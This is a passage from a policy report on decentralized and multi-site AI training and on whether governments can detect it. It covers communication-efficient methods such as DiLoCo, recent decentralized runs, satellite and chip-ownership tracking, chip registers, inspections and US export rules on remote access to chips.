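Memory is a second obstacle. In data parallelism, every participant needs enough memory to hold and train the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. Participants also join and leave without warning, own chips of different speeds, and may send bad results by accident or on purpose. Epoch thinks engineers can deal with unreliable hardware and untrustworthy participants, and considers bandwidth the harder problem.

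### DiLoCo: train alone, then compare

The best-known answer is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Participants exchange results after many batches instead of after each one. A round goes as follows:

1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. It trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, H, adjusting the parameters after each batch as usual.
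3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is the combined effect of all H steps.
4. The participants exchange these differences and average them.
5. They apply the average to the model from step 1, which gives everyone the same new model, and the next round begins.

If θ is the set of parameters at the start of a round and θ_m is participant m's version at the end, the average over M participants is

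Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of all the copies. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a kind of gradient and uses momentum, so each update also continues some of the movement from earlier rounds. This produces a much better model than plain averaging, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026).

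With H set to 500, participants communicate one five-hundredth as often. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments found only a small loss of quality at that setting. Quality drops because the copies drift apart while they train separately, so a step that helps one copy may be slightly wrong for the average.

### Sending less, and sending it in the background

Participants can also compress what they send. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only the numbers that matter most. In a technique called error feedback, each participant saves what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's differences so that it isn't lost.

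SparseLoCo, the method behind the largest decentralized run to date, combines all of these with DiLoCo. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest differences in each block. Each difference takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed for uncompressed 32-bit numbers. Participants also exchange results only once every 30 steps, so they send more than 4,000 times less data than under ordinary data parallelism.

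A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which spreads the traffic evenly. Participants keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late, so they avoid much of the wait.

Both versions still make every participant wait for the slowest one. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo instead lets each group of chips train at its own pace. The groups send fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived once a minimum number of groups have sent some. The program waits briefly for slower groups if there is time to spare, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails can rejoin later with an up-to-date copy of the model.

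Google designed this system to handle chip failures in its own data centers. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, splitting the chips into eight independent groups kept the cluster doing useful work 88 percent of the time. Conventional training that could use fewer or more chips in response to failures did so 58 percent of the time. Because the system tolerates missing chips and mixed hardware, it would also suit a network of volunteers.

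### Splitting the model, and splitting reinforcement learning

None of these methods helps someone whose computer can't hold the model. In that case, a network has to divide the model itself, usually by giving each machine a few layers. Each machine passes its intermediate results to the next, and the corrections travel back. Epoch AI describes a square-cube law for this arrangement. Doubling the model's width gives each machine about four times as much calculation but only twice as much data to pass on, so slow connections delay large models proportionally less than small ones.

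Pluralis Research, a company that works on decentralized training, has compressed the intermediate results up to a hundredfold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. It has also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers. Its *Decentralized Training Looms* claims that there is "no core technical blocker" to decentralized training, although it puts internet bandwidth 100 to 1,000 times below a data center's. Pluralis stands to gain if decentralized training succeeds, but Epoch reaches much the same conclusion about bandwidth.

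Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pre-training. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each machine can do without communicating with the others. A smaller group of machines trains the model on those attempts. In the asynchronous form, the machines generate attempts with a version of the model that is a few updates old, often two to five, while the newest parameters are still in transit.

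Prime Intellect, another company in this field, used the method for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes helped improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The network discarded sets of attempts that were all equally good or bad, since the model can't learn from them. The machines that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. If frontier developers continue to move compute from pre-training into reinforcement learning, more of their work will be possible over slow connections. However, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a conventional centralized cluster.

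### How much ability is lost?

With DiLoCo, the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch interprets experiments that Charles and colleagues published in 2025 as showing that going from one node to eight reduces model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of ten thousand nodes (about 8^4.4) would need about six times (1.5^4.4) the compute of a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

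This estimate extrapolates far beyond a result from eight nodes, and Epoch calls it naive. But any such loss of efficiency would help a government that relies on a compute threshold. By this estimate, a network of 10,000 nodes would have to use 6 × 10^25 FLOP to match a centralized model trained with 10^25, so it would pass the European threshold well before its model was that capable.

Google's results suggest a smaller loss, at least with a few well-equipped groups. In a test with eight groups and a 5-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 percent on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for conventional training. A conventionally trained model in the same paper, with about a twentieth of the compute, scored 60.1. At that rate, losing a factor of 1.5 in compute should have lowered the score by a little over one point. The observed difference was 0.3, which could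 be noise. In the paper's tests, the method also compared better with conventional training as models got larger, but the largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the outcome at a hundred times that size is uncertain.

### The record so far

Where a developer hasn't given a compute total, the figures below come from the 6 × N × D rule.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Participants |
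|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 approved nodes with 8 H100s each |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | | More than 800 nodes |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Anyone with the hardware; up to 20 at a time |
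| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5B test (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Google only |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 rented A100s |

The early models were weak for their compute. Lidin and colleagues tested several on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. INTELLECT-1 scored 33 percent, compared with 42 percent for Meta's Llama 2 7B, which took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP in an ordinary data center. Consilience 40B, from the company Nous Research, scored 24 percent, no better than guessing, though the checkpoint tested came from the first of its training runs. Epoch AI assesses INTELLECT-1 more favorably, estimating that it has about the same general ability as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of compute at around the same time.

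Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67 percent on MMLU, slightly ahead of two centralized models of similar size, Llama 2 70B and LLM360's K2. K2 is the closer comparison because its training used about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, only a little more than Covenant-72B's. K2 was ahead by two to four points on some other tests. After fine-tuning for conversation, Covenant's model did better than K2's at following instructions and on one set of mathematics problems, but clearly worse on another set and on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The training data differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the internet connections, but it shows no sign of a large penalty.

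Its developer, Covenant AI, let anybody take part without approval and paid participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network. A program called Gauntlet tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they reduced the model's error. It also checked whether an update helped more on the data assigned to the participant who submitted it than on other data, which exposes people who copy someone else's work. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 per round.

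Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, so the run used a small pool of professional hardware. Rounds consisted of 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time training. Lidin and colleagues say they assumed no more than 110 megabits per second of upload for each node, which doesn't quite fit their compression figures. One compressed update should be about 16 gigabits, which would take well over two minutes to upload at that speed. Perhaps the limit applied to each chip, or the real connections were faster. Either way, the run is better evidence about small servers with good connections than about home computers.

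The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes the result as a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. Llama 2 70B came out in 2023 and took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so Covenant AI needed a little over half as much compute to match it almost three years later. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the best developers could by then have matched Llama 2 70B with less than a tenth of its compute. Covenant AI published its methods and used public data. The efficiency gains that make compute thresholds outdated so quickly have evidently not all reached decentralized developers, though some of the shortfall may come from decentralized training itself.

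*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get from existing internet links without new fiber. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional data parallelism. Google used its own hardware, so these tests are examples of multi-site training by a large company, but they narrow the gap between that and decentralized training over the internet.

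### Larger models since Covenant-72B

Several later projects have more parameters than Covenant-72B, but none appears to have used more compute. The company Macrocosmos calls Orion-100B the largest distributed pre-training run over the open internet. Its engineers split the model into 16 parts, each on a single A100, and ran three copies of the model across five American data centers. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the system trained at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. The company stopped the run after two days to save money, having used less than 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. A model of Orion-100B's size would normally train on at least 2 trillion tokens, which would take at least seven years at the run's average of 9,000 tokens per second.

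Cruz also argues that splitting the model makes training affordable, since one copy of Orion-100B runs on sixteen A100s that cost $20 an hour, while a Covenant participant needs eight B200s that cost about $50 an hour. But the sixteen A100s have only about a quarter of the computing power of the eight B200s, so they cost more per operation. The advantage of Orion's approach is that a single participant can join for $1.25 an hour.

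The other news comes largely from people with a stake in these networks. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* describes a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes connected over the internet. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports plans to train a far larger model within the part of Bittensor that produced Covenant-72B, after what it calls a governance crisis there. From June to August 2026, the same part of the network held a competition in which participants took turns improving a shared model. The resulting model has 10 billion parameters, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

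### Epoch's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute of the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier training was growing about 5 times a year, and the largest frontier models had taken about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralized ones. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up after

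ln 1,000 / ln (20 / 5) = 5.0 years

Epoch estimates that catching up would take five and a half years. Either figure puts the catch-up around the end of 2030 or in 2031, so the trends alone would only just rule it out this decade. Epoch's stronger reason for doubt is that the networks probably can't gather enough chips to keep growing at this rate.

Epoch doesn't expect bandwidth to stop decentralized training runs from growing. To reduce communication, INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Epoch calculates that stronger compression would have allowed a model eight times larger, and that overlapping communication with training could double that again. Compute grows with the square of model size under the Chinchilla result, so a model 16 times larger would use about 256 times as much compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Not all of these techniques will work together at that scale, but bandwidth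 alone would not keep decentralized runs below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Collecting the chips is harder. Epoch estimates the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. The run's settings imply that this estimate is too high. Twenty participants processed about 236 million tokens in each 21-minute round, which works out to 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, nearly 4,000 times slower than a frontier data center.

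Epoch compares these networks with two large projects that persuaded many people to contribute hardware. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, 100 days would yield about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. But this assumes that the volunteers' machines could train a model at the full rate. If they managed 30 percent, as Epoch assumes for data centers, the total would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, without accounting for the loss of quality across thousands of nodes. Protein simulations also divide neatly into separate jobs, unlike training.

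Bitcoin is the more optimistic comparison. Its miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would pay for a gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining machines can't train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much people will invest in a decentralized network. Bitcoin attracted that investment by paying its miners. Covenant AI also pays its participants, but nobody has shown that a model given away can bring in enough money to do this at a thousand times the scale.

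From these two cases, Epoch concludes that today's largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that with longer runs they could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It thinks this leaves room for three to six more years of rapid growth. At 20-fold growth a year, though, decentralized runs would reach the lower limit in only 1.3 years and the upper limit in 2.8. The frontier would also have advanced by then, and even in the Bitcoin case, decentralized runs would reach their limit with about a twentieth of the compute of frontier runs.

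Growth since December 2025 has been slower than the trend. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch published its forecast, used less than twice the compute of Consilience 40B. At the trend rate of 20-fold growth a year, somebody should have trained a model with roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP by October 2026. This only modestly supports Epoch's pessimism, because there are so few of these runs that one ambitious project could restore the trend.

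### What could prove the forecast wrong

The most plausible route is for owners of mid-sized clusters to pool them. Epoch estimates that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that the largest data centers each held around 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Much of the rest probably stands idle some of the time. Google has tested using idle chips in a training run. In one simulation, four groups of chips trained continuously and up to twelve more joined during half the work, which cut the training time by 38 percent without making the model worse.

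Suppose 40 owners each contributed 2,500 H100s for 100 days. At 40 percent of top speed, the chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each eightfold increase in participants reduces effective compute by a factor of 1.5, the model would be as good as one from a centralized run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold now in law. Renting the chips would cost about $430 million at the price Heim and Koessler assume. Epoch doesn't expect frontier companies to train over the internet, because anyone with that much money can usually get a single cluster and avoid the loss. Decentralized training could make more sense for a coalition of universities, smaller companies or governments, which might have chips but no way to bring them together.

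Growth in frontier compute might also slow. If it fell to twofold a year while decentralized runs kept growing 20-fold a year, the thousandfold gap would close in three years. A treaty could also close the gap by capping the size of the largest runs. Training Covenant-72B already used almost half the 10^24 FLOP that the strictest treaty proposal would allow.

Decentralized developers can cause problems for a compute threshold without catching up with the frontier. If their training runs were to grow 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in early 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Epoch expects improving methods and hardware to keep decentralized models from trailing very far behind in ability, and it notes that these projects tend to publish their parameters. It concludes that the projects limit how large a model regulators can control by monitoring big data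 centers. Whether officials would notice the smaller sites is a separate question.

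## Would training spread over many sites go unnoticed?

Outsiders can find the largest AI data centers from public evidence and estimate their capacity fairly well, but they often miss smaller ones. To notice training spread over many sites, governments would need records of who buys, owns and rents AI chips. They have few such records today, and Ansari found that neither the EU nor Britain has an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report.

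### What gives a large site away

A one-gigawatt data center draws as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The chips turn nearly all of it into heat, and the cooling equipment usually has to be outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation connecting the site to the grid.

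The search often begins with a news report that gives only a rough location. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Free, low-resolution images show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. With commercial images that show details of 30 centimeters or less, researchers can count the fans on each cooling unit.

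Local permits also help reveal data centers. Backup generators usburn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The permit applications often name the owner and include blueprints.

Epoch then estimates the site's capacity in two steps:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

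IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Epoch estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The overheads allow for heat from lighting and power supplies, and for servers' other components. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

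For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip calculations. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. It expects its estimates of IT power across sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to tell a site with 100,000 chips from one with a million. But Epoch adjusted its cooling formula using some of the same sites on which it measured the error, so its estimates for new sites may be less accurate. It once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

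The method also works where local permits are harder to get. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023 until its third building was running in August 2026. The researchers could tell that a building was in use partly from the colored streaks that moving fan blades leave in images. They estimated the operating buildings at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports a check on Epoch's figure of 286 megawatts for all four densely cooled buildings, including one not yet in use. That figure fell between the capacity of the backup generators (230 megawatts) and that of the substation (304 megawatts).

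### Why small sites are harder to find

In November 2026, Epoch's database covered 99 data centers with an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be between 30 and 78 percent. Some of the rest is in older sites or in countries that Epoch has barely studied. Epoch also warns that it misses many data centers below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a great deal of compute. Small sites get less press coverage, and their equipment may look much like an ordinary data center's from above.

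Power use is a poor guide to AI training at small scale, even though governments have better satellites than a research institute can rent and electricity companies already meter every large customer. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, the 2022 language model, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of the capacity of one building at Abilene. A meter would record it, but the reading alone wouldn't show whether the customer was training AI or running a climate simulation or a financial model. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

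Today's legal thresholds are well below the scale at which physical signs are reliable. The table gives the hardware needed to complete a training run in 100 days at 40 percent of the chips' top speed. The power figures use the ratio of IT power to H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data center, with 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The cost figures use Epoch's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, including the chips.

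| Training compute | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 2,900 | 2.5 MW | $94 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 29,000 | 25 MW | $940 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 146,000 | 120 MW | $4.7 billion |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP (ten times Grok 4) | 1.5 million | 1,200 MW | $47 billion |

A run at either threshold could therefore take place in a single building at a site that Epoch might miss, so spreading it over several sites would make little difference to what a satellite can find. Dispersal matters more for the largest runs, but these need so much power that even if a company split one among ten sites, each would still need more than 100 megawatts.

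Frontier developers are also building more visible sites. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A government can learn a good deal about who could train the next frontier model by observing data centers, but it can't find every training run above 10^25 FLOP this way.

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity does not show who is using it. AI companies rent much of their compute, and the contract for a particular building is often secret.

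### Following the chips

A training run of a given size needs at least as many chips spread over thirty buildings as in one. Records of chip production and sales therefore remain useful as sites shrink.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows that outsiders can use public information to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch estimates the number of chips sold mainly from the revenue that companies such as Nvidia report, then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

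Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than its location. In late 2025, the 13 large American data centers that Epoch tracked held only about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, and the largest site held less than 2 percent. The largest site's share has probably risen since. Colossus 2 accounts for 8 percent of the IT power in Epoch's database, so if the database covers 45 percent of the world's compute, Colossus 2 has about 3.6 percent. Most AI compute was therefore already spread over many buildings before anyone tried to train a frontier model across the internet.

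The ownership figures have gaps. Epoch lists the owners of a significant minority of chips as "Other", and its estimates for China exclude smuggled chips. The revenue figures also record a sale when a chip reaches the seller's immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for somebody else. A government could get better data by requiring sellers to report who receives each chip. It could also compare their reports with trade records, as Epoch does. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes its import database, which draws on customs and production data.

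OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies, so a register of chip owners would list Microsoft or Amazon instead. The cloud companies know who their customers are. For billing and fraud detection, they already record the type of chip, hours of use, power draw and network traffic, and Ansari judges that regulators could use this information now.

Software can also use such records to recognize AI training. Ansari cites programs that identified it with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. That accuracy is less useful if training runs are rare. If one job in a thousand were a training run and the program were wrong 5 percent of the time on every kind of job, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each run it found. Researchers haven't systematically tested such programs on customers who try to disguise their training, and accuracy falls when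 a run uses several cloud companies.

A proposal by Egan and Heim avoids some of this. Each cloud company would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal threshold. It wouldn't need to see the customer's data or code. But each total would cover only one company's machines, so officials would have to combine totals from different companies.

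### Money and people

Large purchases leave traces in bank records, loans and tax agreements. At Epoch's average cost, the equipment and buildings for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP come to almost a billion dollars, and splitting them across several sites saves little. Renting would leave a smaller trail, since Heim and Koessler put the compute for such a run at about $70 million. Many companies spend that much on computing for other reasons, so a payment can at most suggest where investigators should look.

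Employees may know more than these records contain. A large run needs engineers who understand its purpose, and a run over many sites is harder to manage. Barnett recommends legal protection for employees who report dangerous work. He adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a secret government program might have trouble recruiting them without anyone noticing. Governments could also assign intelligence agencies to look for dispersed training. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the agencies would do, since they don't publish their methods or failures.

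Today's decentralized projects are easy to find, since a project that recruits strangers, as Covenant AI did, can hardly stay secret. Training would be harder to detect if a single owner, or a small group whose members trust each other, ran it across several sites and wanted to avoid attention.

### Does dispersal defeat the threshold?

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, argues that training across several data centers could make thresholds ineffective. Ball was writing about proposals to make data centers check the identity of customers whose compute use exceeded a threshold, since checking every customer would be far too burdensome. But if each data center compares only its own share of a training run with the threshold, every share may fall below it, leaving no data center with anything to report.

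Ball also thought the necessary methods would improve because almost everyone in AI would benefit. The largest companies need more electricity than one place can supply, universities would like to pool their chips, and Chinese developers have limited access to hardware. But in 2024 he didn't know whether a run could span data centers with different owners or different kinds of chip, and he thought training on millions of home devices was unlikely. He wasn't especially worried that the leading companies would disperse their training to hide it. The training of Covenant-72B has since shown that a run can span sites with different owners, at least when it uses about a twentieth of the compute at the European threshold.

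In 2025, Heim and Pilz told Transformer that fears of distributed training going unnoticed were overstated. They expected more data centers, but said only around a dozen companies owned enough of them to train a frontier model, even with all their sites combined. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent a lot of compute, and if they shared that information, a customer couldn't avoid notice by splitting a training run among them. Transformer added that the sites would still be too large to keep secret and that linking them would require easily visible fiber-optic construction.

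Epoch's later ownership figures support the central claim. The point about fiber is weaker now, since Google's four-region test showed that long-distance training doesn't always need new cables, at least for a model much smaller than frontier models. Transformer itself warned that reinforcement learning, which requires less communication, might remove some of the signs its argument relies on.

The bigger problem, which Barnett raises about untracked chips in general, is that a small share of the world's compute can be enough for a dangerous run. If five companies owned 71 percent of roughly 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, everybody else owned about 4.6 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 percent of that remainder. Most of these 4.6 million belong to ordinary businesses, cloud companies and Chinese firms that have no reason to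 combine them. But far more than a dozen owners could reach a fixed threshold, and their number will grow as chips become cheaper and more plentiful.

So Heim and Pilz have the better argument about frontier models, while Ball has the better argument about a threshold that stays at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that recent methods could make frontier-scale training possible on dispersed hardware outside registration and monitoring rules, and urges governments to design those rules with this in mind. It is still very uncertain how much extra compute such a run would need.

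### What registers and location checks would add

A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. It would fill in Epoch's "Other" category and let an official add up one owner's hardware across all its sites, which isn't possible with reports on individual clusters. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because new chips come from so few factories.

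A register that began today and included every new chip would soon cover most of the world's compute. Kumar and Manning expected the total to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate the register would cover about three quarters of it after one year and 94 percent after two. But the chips that existed at the end of 2025 could perform several hundred runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, so a strict regime would have to find them as well.

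The administrative burden seems modest while five companies own most of the hardware. Resale would be harder to handle, because each new owner would have to report the change of ownership, and smugglers won't report it.

Location checks would make a register more reliable after the first sale. Barnett suggests that governments require new chips to prove their location to function, using a mechanism that owners can't turn off or alter. Chips already in use would lack it. A faulty check could also interrupt legitimate work, and governments would have to trust the mechanism to withstand attackers with the resources of a state. Even a correct location wouldn't reveal whether chips in two cities were training the same model.

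Counting operations on the chip itself would come closer to measuring training compute. Some chips already have counters that engineers use to find faults, but Ansari considers them too easy to manipulate. He cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. By then, the AI capability that led a government to commission the counters might require far less compute.

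Barnett also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from cloud companies. That would keep chips in places where officials can count them. It would also make universities and small firms more dependent on the companies that already own most of the compute, which is a considerable drawback for countries that want more competition in AI.

### Lower limits and inspections

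The revoked American order required reports on clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A run at the European threshold needs only 2,900 H100s for 100 days, so a government would have to set a much lower limit for cluster reports to reveal runs of that size. A lower limit would also make dispersal more expensive, because a developer keeping every site below it would need more sites and lose more efficiency.

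But the number of clusters to monitor can grow quickly as the limit falls. One treaty proposal sets the limit at 16 H100s. At that level, the 4.6 million H100-equivalents outside the five largest owners could in principle form more than 280,000 reportable clusters. The real number would be lower, since many of these chips are in larger clusters. Barnett acknowledges that lower limits make tracking harder and more intrusive.

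He suggests that limiting the total chip memory of an unmonitored cluster might be enough. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the chips have to hold gradients and other working data as well as the model's parameters. A government could therefore allow each cluster enough memory to run a large model but not enough to train it. This might affect fewer ordinary businesses than a very low limit on computing speed. It would do little about small models, and would become less useful if developers got better at dividing one model among separate sites. A company that ran many copies of a model for its customers might also exceed the limit without training anything.

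Barnett also suggests that internet providers look for data transfers typical of dispersed training. He doubts this would work against competent adversaries. The monitoring would cover a great many people who have nothing to do with AI.

Inspectors can check what the other measures leave uncertain, including whether the declared chips are present and what they are being used for. For domestic developers, Barnett raises the option of permanent inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For inspections between rival states, he points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspections are practical at a few dozen large data centers, but if training were spread over thousands of small ones, a government would first need a register, a financial lead or a report from an employee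 to know where to send its inspectors.

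## What can a government learn about training on foreign hardware?

A government can learn about training abroad from any company subject to its laws that sold the chips, runs the data center or develops the model. If there is no such company, the government must rely on satellite images, intelligence work and whatever the developer publishes.

| Case | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer rents chips in a third country | Customer checks, contracts, bills and logs of chip use | The data center and any cloud company in between; the chip seller may have the customer checks |
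| Somebody diverts chips from their declared buyer | Export papers as far as the declared buyer, and little after that | The exporter and customs offices |
| A developer uses chips made outside American control | Production and sales records | The designer, the factory and their own government |
| A domestic developer trains abroad | The developer's own count of its compute, and bills from the data center | The developer and the data center |

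A domestic developer that trains abroad is the easiest to monitor, because it still has to obey the law at home. The European, California and New York thresholds don't depend on where the chips are. But the government loses an independent check on the compute figure the developer reports, since it normally can't send inspectors into another country or order a foreign data center to hand over its logs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions that the American president has talked about restricting US companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

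### Renting chips in a third country

A Chinese company that can't buy the best American chips may still be able to train on them by renting time in someone else's data center. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened export controls on China in the early 2020s. Companies built data centers there to sell computing to Chinese customers.

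The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover computing sold as a service. The provider ships nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. In May 2025 the bureau warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms could be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

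The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now restricts such rentals directly. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, while the bureau was still collecting comments. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance, a measure of chip speed) to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

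Chip sellers do much of the checking. Before a sale, the seller has to obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including checks on whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The bureau wants to catch companies that restructure or spin off a unit to avoid the rule. If the data center can't or won't answer, the seller is presumed under the rule to know of a prohibited use until it resolves the doubt.

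A data center needs a license under the rule if it later begins to provide more computing than the limit, even with chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a license is also needed when someone else uses the computing to train or supply models for a restricted company.

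The limit treats linked data centers as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough to connect them. This partly addresses the problem Ball raised in 2024, that each data center's operator might see only its own share of a training run. But because the limit applies to a single data center or linked group, it doesn't give the government a customer's total usage across unrelated providers.

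It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them combined. The rule refers to access for "companies", which suggests a combined total, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a single company. A data center with ten small Chinese customers could be above the limit if their use is combined and far below it if each customer is counted separately.

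Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license even when no Chinese customer is involved, because the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

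One large gap in the rule is data centers inside the United States. According to the National Law Review's analysis, the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips there, because those chips have never left the country. The cloud company would know its customer, but the rule doesn't require it to tell anyone.

### What the limit allows

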